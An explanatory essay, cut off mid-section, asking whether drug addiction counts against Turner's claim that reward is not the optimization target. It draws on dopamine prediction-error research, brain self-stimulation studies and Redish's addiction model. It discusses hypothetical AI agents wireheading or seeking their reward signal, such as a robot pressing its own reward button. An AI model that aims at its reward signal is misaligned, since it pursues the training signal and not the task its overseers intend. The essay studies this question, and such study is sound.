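# Drug addiction as a counterexample to the claim that reward is not the optimization target

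## What does "reward is not the optimization target" claim, and how could addiction refute it?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number that rates the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of actions that brought high numbers. Computer scientists call this number the reward and use it to train game-playing programs, robots and chatbots. Psychologists studied the same kind of learning in animals long before, and neuroscientists have since found signals in the brain that behave much like quantities in the computer scientists' equations.

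Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a learner trained on reward does not generally end up wanting reward. People addicted to drugs look like a counterexample, because a chemical acts on the brain's reward system and some of those who take it go on to organize their lives around getting more. A commenter raised this objection under Turner's later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. The commenter argued that many people would stimulate their own reward systems if they reliably could, and that people do get addicted to drugs, so it is plausible that AI systems will care about literal reward too.

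How much damage the objection does depends on what Turner claimed, which is narrower than his title.

### How a reward changes a learner

A learner's policy is the learned rule that turns a situation into an action. In current AI systems, the policy is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers (weights) that convert a description of the situation into a probability for each possible action. Training changes the weights. A reward often arrives long after the behaviour that earned it. For example, a chess program may get a single number at the end of a sixty-move game. Credit assignment is the process that determines which earlier thoughts and actions a reward will strengthen.

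A toy case shows the mechanics. Take a robot with one decision, to pick up a piece of trash or pass it by, and one input, which is 1 when trash is in view and 0 when it is not. In the simplest of the methods that Turner has in mind, the weight on that input changes after each attempt by this amount:

change in weight = step size × reward × (action − probability of acting) × input

Here "action" is 1 if the robot picked the trash up and 0 if not. Suppose the robot picks up visible trash 20% of the time, does so now, and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the weight rises by 0.8. The usual S-shaped curve for converting weights into probabilities then gives about a 36% chance that the robot picks up trash the next time it sees some. If no trash had been in view, the input would have been 0 and the weight would not have changed.

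The reward sets the size of the change and has no further role. It is not one of the network's inputs, so the network chooses its next action in response to trash, not the score. If we add an input that is 1 whenever the wall is blue and train the network in a blue room, the weight on that input rises too, because training credits whatever was active when the action occurred. Training would also strengthen a feature inside the network that represented "reward is coming", provided the network had such a feature and it was active at the time. Much of the dispute is about whether those two conditions hold.

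### The pizza and the button

In Turner's first example, you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste of a bite releases reward in your brain. Credit assignment then picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as thinking that it would be fun to see your friends, thinking that the shop is close, taking out your wallet after ordering, and bringing the slice in front of you to your mouth when you're hungry. All of these become more likely in similar situations, and none of them is about reward.

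Turner then gives an exception. Suppose someone eats the same slice while thinking about how rewarding it will be, or how it will activate their reward circuitry. Credit assignment strengthens those thoughts too, so this person acts for the sake of reward a little more often, which gives the thoughts more chances to be strengthened. Turner describes this as a path to wireheading, which means getting reward by acting on the reward mechanism itself instead of the thing it is meant to measure. He adds that even this person was also thinking about the street and the shop, so the reward-focused thoughts would not get all the credit.

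The other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. Turner thinks the word "reward" is misleading here because it suggests pleasure, so he substitutes "cognition-updater". Later in training, the robot learns that button presses cause updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become likelier to do so again, but Turner sees nothing in its history that would make it care about that, since the computations that training has strengthened concern trash. A robot with some foresight even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about the button and leave the trash on the floor.

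One objection is that the young robot's network might already contain the thought "if putting this away leads to reward, put it away", which training could then strengthen. Turner replies that one might as well ask why it doesn't contain "if putting this away leads to a blue wall, put it away". This reply is too quick, because blue walls go with success in only one room, whereas reward goes with success in every room and every task. Elsewhere in the essay, Turner largely concedes the point. He observes that if an agent is trained on many different tasks, such as mazes and sonnets, all of them might strengthen reward-directed thinking, while each separate skill is strengthened only by its own task. By 2025 he had also stopped relying on the argument that reward-directed thoughts would come too late in training, at least for language models, which are trained on text about reward before their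 reinforcement learning begins.

Turner does better against the argument from selection. According to this argument, training keeps whatever gets a lot of reward, so it must favour agents that want reward. But evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Suppose also that a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selection for reward is then equally strong selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so high scores alone can't show which of the three the robot is after. Turner accepts that trained agents might seek reward, and concludes only that the selection argument cannot establish that they do.

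### Two claims under one title

Turner makes two claims. The first is a prediction that trained agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The second is that reward causes changes in the network, as in the toy equation above, and what the agent values afterwards depends on which changes accumulated. He compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent's thinking. Many practitioners instead treat a reward function as a list of how good various outcomes are, so that a reward of 1 for clearing trash means cleared trash is worth 1, and Turner thinks this is a mistake.

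The 2022 essay took its thesis about the nature of reward further, concluding that reward is "not an optimization target at all". Turner later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe the trained agent's values. The softer claim is the defensible one, because the stronger one is hard to reconcile with the example of the pizza eater who is motivated by reward, and with the essay's own acknowledgment, near the end, that reward can be an agent's target.

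Addiction could refute only the prediction about what trained agents value. It doesn't count against the thesis that reward shapes agents. If someone craves a brain signal because earlier signals of that kind trained them to, then reward has shaped them.

### What counts as a reward optimizer

To make the prediction testable, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. In the pizza case, such an agent would choose the reward without eating over eating without the reward. He adds that an agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or running a search for it.

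So the definition covers more than valuing the signal. Imagine that the trash robot bumped into its button often enough in early training to acquire a reflex: button in view, press. Offered a choice between button and trash it goes for the button every time. It is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, although nothing in it stands for reward and it is odd to say that it values anything about the button. A person who takes a drug out of pure reflex would be in the same position. They would satisfy the behavioural definition and still leave untouched the thesis that trained agents do not come to value their reward signal. (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, draw the line elsewhere: a reward-seeking model must act on beliefs about what its grader rewards, but need not value reward for itself.)

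"Wireheading" describes an act, whatever the motive. Anyone who takes a drug that works on the reward system has wireheaded to some degree, but doing so once at a party does not make them a reward optimizer.

In a footnote, Turner asks whether people would choose pizza without the pleasure of eating it or the pleasure without the pizza. He guesses that most would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry. This is almost exactly the choice that defines a reward optimizer, so if reward means pleasure, ordinary people pass the test for reward optimization even without drugs. Turner concludes only that people are weakly motivated by experience, and one answer about pizza falls well short of showing that they "reliably" choose reward. But he also says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error, the brain signal that many neuroscientists think drives learning, and he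 doubts they are the same thing. Until that is settled, it is unclear whether the pizza choice tests his thesis at all.

### How far the claim reaches

In the text, Turner qualifies the unqualified claim in his title. He writes that reward is not "in general" what trained agents optimize and that they will not "primarily" value it, though he expects generally intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values around reward. In September 2023 he added a note saying that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, and names two, REINFORCE and PPO.

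A model-free learner, like the trash robot, uses the rewards it gets to directly adjust how it tends to act. A model-based learner also learns how the world responds to its actions and uses this to plan. If it ranks plans by the reward it predicts from each, it has to represent reward somewhere, which the trash robot did not. Turner thought the main lessons would carry over to such systems, but allowed that the choice of algorithm might affect which values develop.

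People plan at least some of the time, so a strict reading of the 2023 note could exclude addicts as counterexamples. But if human learning is outside the essay's scope, that also excludes the pizza eater and the observation that most people do not wirehead, which Turner cites in his own favour. Turner does not exclude humans. He writes that they are "probably RL agents in the appropriate ways" and names human motivation as the best remaining evidence against his claim. Some people value the updating signal strongly, though not exclusively, and many seem to value it weakly. He concludes that agents which strongly value the signal cannot be ruled out, but should not be expected by default.

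### The argument from addiction

Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Human brains learn by reinforcement. A signal inside the brain makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again.
2. Addictive drugs set off that signal directly, without the food, company or success that would ordinarily have to come first.
3. Some people who take these drugs come to pursue what sets off the signal above almost everything else.
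4. So learning by reinforcement can turn a learner into a reward-seeker.

Turner accepts the opening premise. He also concedes that an AI that hit its reward button by accident early in training would become more likely to hit it again, which is close to a small-scale version of the whole argument. The argument's description of how addicted people behave is well supported. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting" of Potentially Problematic Behaviors and Substance Uses* describes how casual use can become compulsive and persist after the harm outweighs the benefit, damaging health, work and family. It also notes that regular use of recreational drugs, including alcohol, raises no serious concern for the vast majority of users.

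Both of those facts matter, because the conclusion says only that reinforcement *can* produce a reward-seeker. An addict would refute the claim that it never does, but Turner doesn't make that claim. He is arguing against people who think that a reinforcement learner must come to maximize reward, by definition or by design. He uses drugs against them himself, arguing that a learning process with that guarantee would eventually send you across the world for cocaine. A single person who could have taken up heroin and preferred not to is enough to refute their view.

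Turner does hold that reward-seeking is not the default, but a single case of addiction does little to settle whether he is right. More depends on how many people exposed to a drug come to pursue it above all else, and on whether taking a drug resembles anything in an agent's ordinary training. A defender of Turner can say that evolution never prepared the brain for purified cocaine, so addiction shows what happens when someone gives a learner direct access to its reward. A critic can answer that capable agents will find such access for themselves. Olli Järviniemi, whose review ranked the essay among the best LessWrong posts of its year, later worried that readers of the review would think reward-seeking unlikely, and added that such behaviour is "totally compatible" with Turner's point and, in some forms, very likely. Similarly, someone can agree with the whole essay and still expect a fair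 number of people to become addicts.

### Four things "reward" can mean in a brain

A more serious weakness is that the word "reward" appears only in the conclusion of the numbered argument, where it could mean any of four things.

- The drug. Neuroscientists often call the thing itself a reward. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes rewards as objects that induce learning, approach, choice and emotion. Fruit juice is a reward in this sense and so is cocaine.
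- The pleasure. This is what a person feels on consuming the thing. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed around 1990 to split reward into "liking", "wanting" and learning, a division that *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* treats as a turning point in research on pleasure. "Liking" is the pleasure, and "wanting" is the motivational pull towards a reward.
- The expected value. This is a forecast of how much reward is still to come. It can be high when there is no pleasure at all, for example on a cold walk to the pizza shop, and in many models of learning it is the quantity on which choices depend.
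- The dopamine teaching signal. Dopamine is a chemical messenger, and brief bursts of it are thought to carry the reward prediction error: the reward received, plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before.

The teaching signal can be very different from pleasure, as an example with invented numbers shows. You are walking along expecting no reward when you see the sign of a pizza shop whose pizza you know to be worth 10. You haven't received any reward yet, but the value you expect has risen from 0 to 10, so the error is 10. When you eat the pizza, you receive the 10 you expected and expect nothing more, so the error is 0. The teaching signal is therefore 10 when you see the sign and 0 during the meal, although the meal is presumably the pleasant part.

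None of the four is quite what a programmer means by reward. In the equations, the reward number is one of the terms used to calculate the prediction error. Neuroscientists doubt that any single signal in the brain corresponds to this number, and it may be better to think of it as a summary of many systems' evaluations of how good or bad things are. Turner's "cognition-updater" fits the teaching signal best, since that signal does the updating, but his pizza story starts from a taste, and the question in his footnote is about pleasure.

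The premises need different meanings of "reward". The premise that brains learn by reinforcement concerns the teaching signal and the expected values it trains. The premise that drugs set off the reinforcer directly also concerns the teaching signal, and a drug can feel good without this being true. The premise about what addicted people pursue rests on the observation that they pursue the drug, but watching them buy it doesn't show whether they do so for the pleasure or because their brains have attached a high expected value to it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that in vulnerable people drugs can lastingly amplify "wanting" without any increase in "liking". If they are right, people can pursue a drug more without enjoying it more, so the strength of a craving is a poor guide to pleasure.

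Addiction threatens Turner's prediction about values only if the addicted person pursues the reward signal itself, or at least pleasure if that counts as the brain's reward, and not just the drug. The trash robot pursues trash, which brings reward, but this does not show that the robot is pursuing reward. Similarly, pursuing heroin does not show that a person is interested in the burst of dopamine it brings.

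The parallel is imperfect because the robot's reward was meant to encourage clearing trash, whereas heroin provides neither food nor company. A person who gives up meals and friends for it has chosen something very like reward without the task. That may well be enough for a counterexample under Turner's behavioural definition, but it is not enough to refute the thesis about what trained agents value. For that, it would help to know whether people and animals still work for the drug when something blocks its effect on dopamine, and whether they will work for the dopamine signal when there is no drug.

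## What do drugs and electrodes do to the brain's reward signal?

Neuroscientists have run both experiments. They have removed dopamine from animals that were taking drugs, and they have given animals a lever that activates their dopamine neurons without any drug. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons normally do.

### How dopamine came to look like a teaching signal

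Most dopamine neurons are in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres run forward to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure that helps select actions. The nucleus accumbens is the lower front part of the striatum.

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) draws on recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. Most of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a drop of fruit juice, but not when it felt a puff of air on its hand.

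The next test showed that the neurons were not simple food detectors. A monkey learned to touch a lever for juice when a small light came on. Early in training, the neurons fired in a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the burst came when the light turned on, and the juice no longer produced one. If the juice didn't arrive, the neurons' firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

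A learning algorithm from computer science produces the same pattern. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had brought it into psychology in the early 1980s, and its error term is:

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t)

This is the reward prediction error from the pizza example, where r(t) is the reward, V(t) is the value expected before and V(t+1) is the value expected a moment later. It adds only γ, a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

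Suppose the juice is worth 1, γ is 1, and the light comes on at times the monkey can't predict. Suppose also that after each trial the value of the light moves by half of the error at the juice. The errors then run as follows:

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Later trial without juice | about 1 | about −1 |

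The formula closely fits the monkey recordings, but such recordings show only that the neurons fire as if they carried the error. They don't show how the brain does the subtraction. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes a test of the mechanism by Campbell, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues at Harvard. Their mice smelled an odour and then, instead of water, got a pulse of light that activated their dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. With training, one class of striatal neurons began responding to the odour, as it does when an odour predicts water. When the researchers stimulated that class directly, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then dipped, even in untrained mice. A burst with a delayed dip roughly subtracts what was happening a moment ago from what is happening now, which is the V(t+1) − V(t) part of the formula.

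The team measured the animals' facial expressions rather than their choices, and Uchida doesn't claim that all reward learning works this way. The result also doesn't rule out a rival model, in which dopamine signals whether a recent event caused a meaningful one. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist who was not involved, pointed out that nobody knows how the brain sets the value of a reward, r(t) in the formula.

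Still, the odour came to predict a pulse of dopamine alone much as it would have come to predict water, so at least in this circuit, the dopamine signal can substitute for the reward.

### How drugs raise dopamine

When a dopamine neuron fires, it releases dopamine into the narrow gap between itself and the next cell. The dopamine acts on receptors there until transporter proteins pump it back into the neuron. Addictive drugs interfere with this process at different points.

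Cocaine blocks the transporter, so the dopamine a neuron releases when it fires stays in the gap and keeps acting. Amphetamine enters the neuron, largely through the same transporter. It then pushes dopamine out of the packets that store it and makes the transporter run in reverse, so dopamine flows into the gap whether or not the neuron is firing.

Nicotine mimics acetylcholine, another of the brain's messengers. It opens receptors on the dopamine neurons, which lets positive ions in and makes the neurons fire more. Opioids such as heroin and morphine act less directly. They suppress the inhibitory neurons that normally slow the dopamine neurons' firing, so the dopamine neurons fire more.

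None of these drugs exactly copies a prediction error. The natural dopamine burst lasts a fraction of a second. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice that pressed a lever for cocaine. Dopamine surged several seconds after an infusion began and stayed high for minutes. Such a long rise overlaps with whatever else the animal does in those minutes, so it presumably assigns credit less precisely than a burst tied to one event.

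Cocaine also continues to trigger a dopamine response after the animal learns to expect it. When the same mice worked for a drop of fat solution, their dopamine response to the fat disappeared as they learned to predict it. David Redish built a theory of addiction on this difference.

Drug-taking depends on dopamine more for some drugs than for others. *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues, 2015), from the same Geneva laboratory, lists results that count against dopamine as the whole explanation. Cocaine also blocks the transporters for serotonin and norepinephrine. Mice without a dopamine transporter, in which cocaine has lost its main way of raising dopamine, still gave themselves cocaine. In other experiments, animals that could not produce dopamine still took a drug or preferred the place where they had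 received it. Later work resolved some of these puzzles, partly by studying mice that lacked more than one transporter.

The doubts are most serious for opioids, which act on receptors in many parts of the brain. Some researchers hold that opioids are rewarding without dopamine, at least at first. But *Dopamine Neurons Projecting to Medial Shell of the Nucleus Accumbens Drive Heroin Reinforcement* (Corre, van Zessen and colleagues, 2018) traced heroin's reinforcing effect in mice to one group of dopamine neurons.

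The evidence that addictive drugs directly trigger the brain's teaching signal is fairly strong for cocaine and amphetamine but contested for heroin. Describing heroin users as pursuing dopamine therefore relies on the most disputed part of the evidence.

### Rats and people with electrodes

A drug spreads through the whole brain, whereas a weak current from a fine electrode excites a region about a millimetre across. In the early 1950s, James Olds, at McGill University, let a rat with an implanted electrode wander around an open field and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Olds and a graduate student, Peter Milner, then let rats trigger the current themselves and published the results in 1954.

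The lever these rats pressed sent electric current into their brains. They received no drug, although people sometimes retell the experiment as one about cocaine. Experiments in which rats inject themselves with drugs are a separate line of research, which began in the 1960s.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes rats in a small box that could step on a pedal to get up to half a second of current to the brain. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay beneath the box's only opening, and about five times an hour after that. With an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that helps to control hunger and sex, rats commonly stepped on the pedal around 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

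Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze to test whether the rats sought the current or whether the cramped box merely produced some sort of compulsion. The rats took more than 100 seconds on average to reach the pedal on the first run of the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the first runs of the next three days. They had not yet received any current that day when they made those later runs, so the lingering effect of a recent jolt can't explain why they got faster.

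In another apparatus, rats had to cross an electrified grid to get more stimulation. Well-fed rats endured far more painful shocks for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

How much the rats pressed the pedal depended on where the electrode was. When they had access to the pedal around the clock, rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down considerably, as though they had had enough, but rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not. Hunger raised the pressing rate at some sites, and male sex hormones raised it at others. The current probably entered circuits normally involved in eating and sex.

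In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for their only food or another for brain stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they would have starved. The schedule was harsh, since rats with food always available could have had both food and stimulation.

There are a few human cases. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave patients control of electrodes in their own brains. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), he reported on two patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. Heath's work later became notorious, and *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* uses one of his group's experiments, on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures,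 as a clear example of mind control.

*Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes a 1986 medical report on a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had placed an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. She discovered that the electrode also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged for someone to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back.

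This is literal wireheading. But the electrode was in the thalamus rather than among the dopamine neurons, and the stimulation felt good, so we can't tell from this case whether she was seeking the pleasure or something else.

### Firing dopamine neurons and nothing else

An electrode excites many kinds of cell at once, whereas optogenetics can target one type of neuron. Researchers use a virus to insert the gene for a light-sensitive protein into those neurons, then run an optical fibre into the brain. Light from the fibre makes the neurons fire without directly activating their neighbours.

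In the 2015 experiments, Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area with light. Each reward started after a five-second delay and consisted of 30 short bursts of light over about 15 seconds. Mice could earn up to 80 rewards in two hours, and trained mice earned all 80 in less than one hour. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such interest in the lever.

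Two further tests linked the behaviour to addiction. Injecting cocaine just before a session cut the number of stimulations from about 85 to about 30 at the highest dose, as would be expected if the drug already produced part of the light's effect. After 30 days away from the apparatus, the mice pressed eagerly for the cue that had accompanied the stimulation, even though the laser was off.

Other groups have found similar results. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues, 2013), mice learned to press for stimulation of dopamine neurons next to the ventral tegmental area, and did not slow down as they do when they get full from food. *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation of conditioned approach behavior* (Ilango, Kesner and colleagues, 2014) found that mice also learned quickly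 to press a lever for stimulation, and soon pressed less when the lever stopped delivering it. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), monkeys chose between two identical drinks by looking at one of two cues, and stimulation came with only one of the drinks. The stimulation increased the value of that drink's cue.

Pressing a lever with no penalty falls well short of addiction, so the Geneva group paired every third stimulation with a mild foot shock, which was strong enough to stop mice completely from pressing for sugar. Some mice cut their self-stimulation by more than 80%, others cut it by less than 20%, and only one fell in between.

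When the researchers repeated the test with cocaine, 5 of 22 mice kept taking it despite the shocks. In *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum is associated with punishment-resistance compulsive-like cocaine self-administration*, 8 of 35 did. More mice seem to persevere for direct stimulation. In the 2026 study by Pascoli and colleagues, 52 of 124 mice (42%) persevered for light, although the shock was slightly stronger. Doses and procedures differ between these experiments, so the comparison is rough.

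In a 2018 follow-up from the same laboratory, every mouse could stimulate its own dopamine neurons at will, but again only a fraction kept doing so once it hurt. The study linked their persistence to a strengthened pathway from the frontal cortex to the striatum. *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported the same split in a different laboratory.

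### Whether electrodes work through dopamine

Drugs that block dopamine reduce electrical self-stimulation, which suggests that Olds's rats were also working for dopamine. But dopamine fibres are thin and lack the fatty insulation that makes other fibres easy to excite, so weak currents rarely activate them. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) describes how researchers long reconciled these facts. On the usual account, the current excites insulated fibres, which in turn excite the dopamine neurons that produce the reward.

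Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues (2020) tested this account in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path*. Rats held down a lever to get light delivered to their dopamine neurons. The researchers varied the strength of the light and how long the rats had to hold the lever, and measured what share of their time the rats spent on the task. Then they gave the rats a drug that blocks the dopamine transporter.

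The drug made rats work for weaker light and accept longer holding times. In an earlier study of electrical stimulation, the same drug made rats accept longer holding times but did not make weaker stimulation more effective. If the current were rewarding because it drove dopamine neurons, boosting those neurons' output should have had the same kind of effect in both studies. The researchers concluded that the reward signals from electrical stimulation and from dopamine neurons travel by separate routes that meet further along.

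The conclusion depends on a mathematical model of how reward grows with stimulation, particularly the assumption that this growth levels off. If the conclusion is right, dopamine neurons are one input to the system that evaluates rewards, but not every reward has to pass through them. The behavior of the famous rats that pressed a lever thousands of times an hour would then be weak evidence about what animals will do for a dopamine signal, and the optogenetic experiments would be the relevant evidence.

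### How strong the signal has to be

Fifteen seconds of repeated bursts is far more than a drop of juice produces. Pascoli and colleagues (2026) therefore compared a short stimulation of two bursts with a long one of thirty. The mice, which had not been kept hungry, could choose between light and a drop of tasty fat solution.

With the short stimulation, 40% of 68 mice preferred the fat, 41% had no clear preference and 19% preferred the light. The researchers then offered 27 of the mice the long stimulation. About a quarter had preferred the light all along, about half switched towards it, and the remaining 22% kept preferring the fat. When choosing the light brought a risk of shock, two thirds of another group of 27 went back to the fat and one third kept choosing the light.

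The mice's preference for cocaine also depended on the dose. At the higher dose, 55% of mice preferred it to the fat. At the lower dose, the mice either preferred the fat or had no preference.

Repeating the short stimulation did not have the same effect as making it stronger. Another group of mice had at least 500 more trials with it over about a month and came no closer to preferring it. If anything, the mice without a preference drifted slightly towards the fat.

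These choices are hard to explain if mice simply choose whichever option delivers more dopamine. When they chose, even the short light delivered much more than the fat, which by then produced almost none on arrival, yet only one mouse in five preferred the light. The dopamine response to the light was also about the same size in mice that preferred it and mice that didn't, but their responses to the cues differed. Mice tended to choose the reward whose cue triggered the larger dopamine burst, and that burst seems to reflect how much the individual mouse values the coming reward.

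Melissa Sharpe's group stimulated dopamine neurons in rats at different frequencies. The group had earlier found that brief stimulation at 20 pulses per second, which is close to a natural prediction error, helps rats learn that one neutral event follows another. In 2024 the group reported that the same frequency did not support robust self-stimulation. Rats worked for it when every press produced stimulation, but not when each stimulation required more presses. At 50 pulses per second, they worked hard for the stimulation and treated it as a specific reward in its own right.

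Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the Geneva mice pressed up to three times per reward for bursts at 20 pulses per second, repeated for 15 seconds. But both laboratories found that a signal of roughly natural size motivates animals only weakly, even though it is large enough to produce learning.

Animals will therefore work for the dopamine signal itself, without food or drugs. Turner's behavioural test for a reward optimizer is whether it chooses reward without the task. If "reward" means the teaching signal, a mouse that reliably passes up fat for light comes close to meeting that test. Most mice did this only when the signal was much stronger than an ordinary reward produces, and most of those stopped seeking it when they risked a shock.

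It is harder to say whether the mice value the signal. Dopamine strengthens the actions that come before it, so a mouse might press out of a trained reflex, like the trash robot with its button. The rats that treated stimulation as a specific reward are some evidence that animals aim for it, but they did so at 50 pulses per second and not at 20.

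## What does learning theory predict when a drug acts on the learning signal itself?

Once Schultz's monkeys expected the juice, it no longer produced a prediction error, so it taught them nothing new, though they presumably still enjoyed it. (Some methods for training language models work similarly, because they compare each reward with an average.) Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the animal expects the drug. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, worked out what effect this should have on learning.

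### An error that expectation cannot cancel

Redish takes the standard error formula and adds a term, D, for the dopamine that the drug releases:

δ = max{ γᵈ[R + V(new)] − V(old) + D, D }

R is the ordinary reward, V(old) and V(new) are the values of the situations the agent has just left and just entered, and γᵈ discounts for a delay of length d. The "max" picks the larger of the two expressions inside the braces, so the error δ cannot fall below D, however much the agent already expects. After each step, the value of the old situation changes by the learning rate times δ.

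Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, food gives a reward of 10, and a drug gives no ordinary reward but has a D of 1. The first meal produces an error of 10 and raises food's value by 1. The second produces an error of 9 and raises it by 0.9, and so on until the value levels off at 10. Every use of the drug produces an error of 1, so the drug's value keeps rising by 0.1 each time.

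| Times consumed | Value of food | Value of drug | Value of drug without the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, D is added to the error with no floor, so expectation can cancel it and the drug behaves like any other reward worth 1. The runaway growth therefore comes entirely from the floor. Redish justifies the floor by pointing out that cocaine acts on dopamine directly, but it is still an assumption about biology, and most of the later evidence against the model is evidence against that assumption.

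Redish's agents choose options in proportion to their learned values, so they sometimes pick the worse one. An agent can therefore take the drug a hundred times while food is better. His simulated drug also has an ordinary reward of 1.0, which gets the agent started. Its D is only 0.025, so at a learning rate of 0.1, it would take 400 uses to add another 1 to the drug's value. This means casual use can turn into compulsion without any change in what the drug does to the brain.

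The simulated agents resemble addicted people in some ways. The longer they had been using the drug, the larger the alternative reward had to be to draw them away. A price increase that cut their choices of an ordinary reward by about 15% cut their choices of the drug by only about 8%. Real drug users also take less when the price rises or when someone offers them money instead, but price affects their demand less than it affects demand for ordinary rewards.

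Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, since the brain adapts to repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which each use of the drug shrinks the effect of all rewards, and of D, by 1%. In the example above, the drug's value would then level off near 10. But food would become less rewarding too, so the drug would overtake it after about 70 uses rather than 100.

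### A large reward and a corrupted update

A drug could produce the same preference by being a very large reward. A 2009 model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues works this way, multiplying the reward by a factor for how strongly the drug's cue attracts the animal. Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* that an agent with a factor of 2 and a reward of 5 behaves exactly as if the reward were 10. If it turns down a reward of 8 for the drug, it is still maximizing reward, but with an inflated value for the drug. The economists' theory of "rational addiction" also describes a maximizer, one who stays addicted because they discount the later benefits of quitting more than its immediate downsides.

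In Redish's model, the reward is accurate, but the agent updates its values incorrectly. The drug in the worked example never supplies any ordinary reward, yet after 200 uses the agent values it at 20, which doesn't correspond to any reward it has received or will receive. Every time it picks the drug over food, it gives up a reward of 10. Redish calls this behaviour irrational and for that reason contrasts it with rational addiction.

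The agent isn't maximizing the dopamine signal either. After 50 meals and 50 uses of the drug, another meal would produce an error of almost 0 on arrival, while another dose would produce an error of 1. An agent that maximized this error would already prefer the drug. Redish's agent still prefers food because it chooses by learned value, which is 9.9 for food and only 5.0 for the drug. Once the drug's value has passed food's, an observer who saw only the agent's choices could easily mistake it for a reward-seeker.

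The two faults have opposite implications for Turner's argument. If drugs are very large rewards, an addict who gives up everything else for them looks like a learner that has learned to maximize reward. If drugs corrupt the update, reward-related chemistry has shaped the addict's behaviour without making reward its aim, which fits Turner's picture of reward as a chisel. If "reward" means R, such an agent would also fail part of his definition of a reward optimizer, because it doesn't get much reward. If "reward" means the dopamine signal, the agent passes the behavioural test after about 100 uses, but it still doesn't represent the signal or care about it.

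All this matters for real addicts only if the model describes them, and its predictions have a mixed record.

### Do drugs escape blocking?

If cocaine releases dopamine however well the animal expects it, then a trained animal should show two dopamine surges, one at the cue and one at the drug. This prediction has held up fairly well. Researchers had already seen both surges in rats trained with cocaine. Redish's *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021) adds a complication from a later experiment, which found the two surges in different parts of the nucleus accumbens. The surges show that the drug still releases dopamine after training, but they don't establish the model's floor, which also requires that this dopamine keep raising the drug's value.

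Blocking is a better test. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same food. The rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food, leaving no error to drive learning. Under Redish's formula, a drug always leaves an error of at least D, so a rat should learn about the light even when the tone already predicts the drug.

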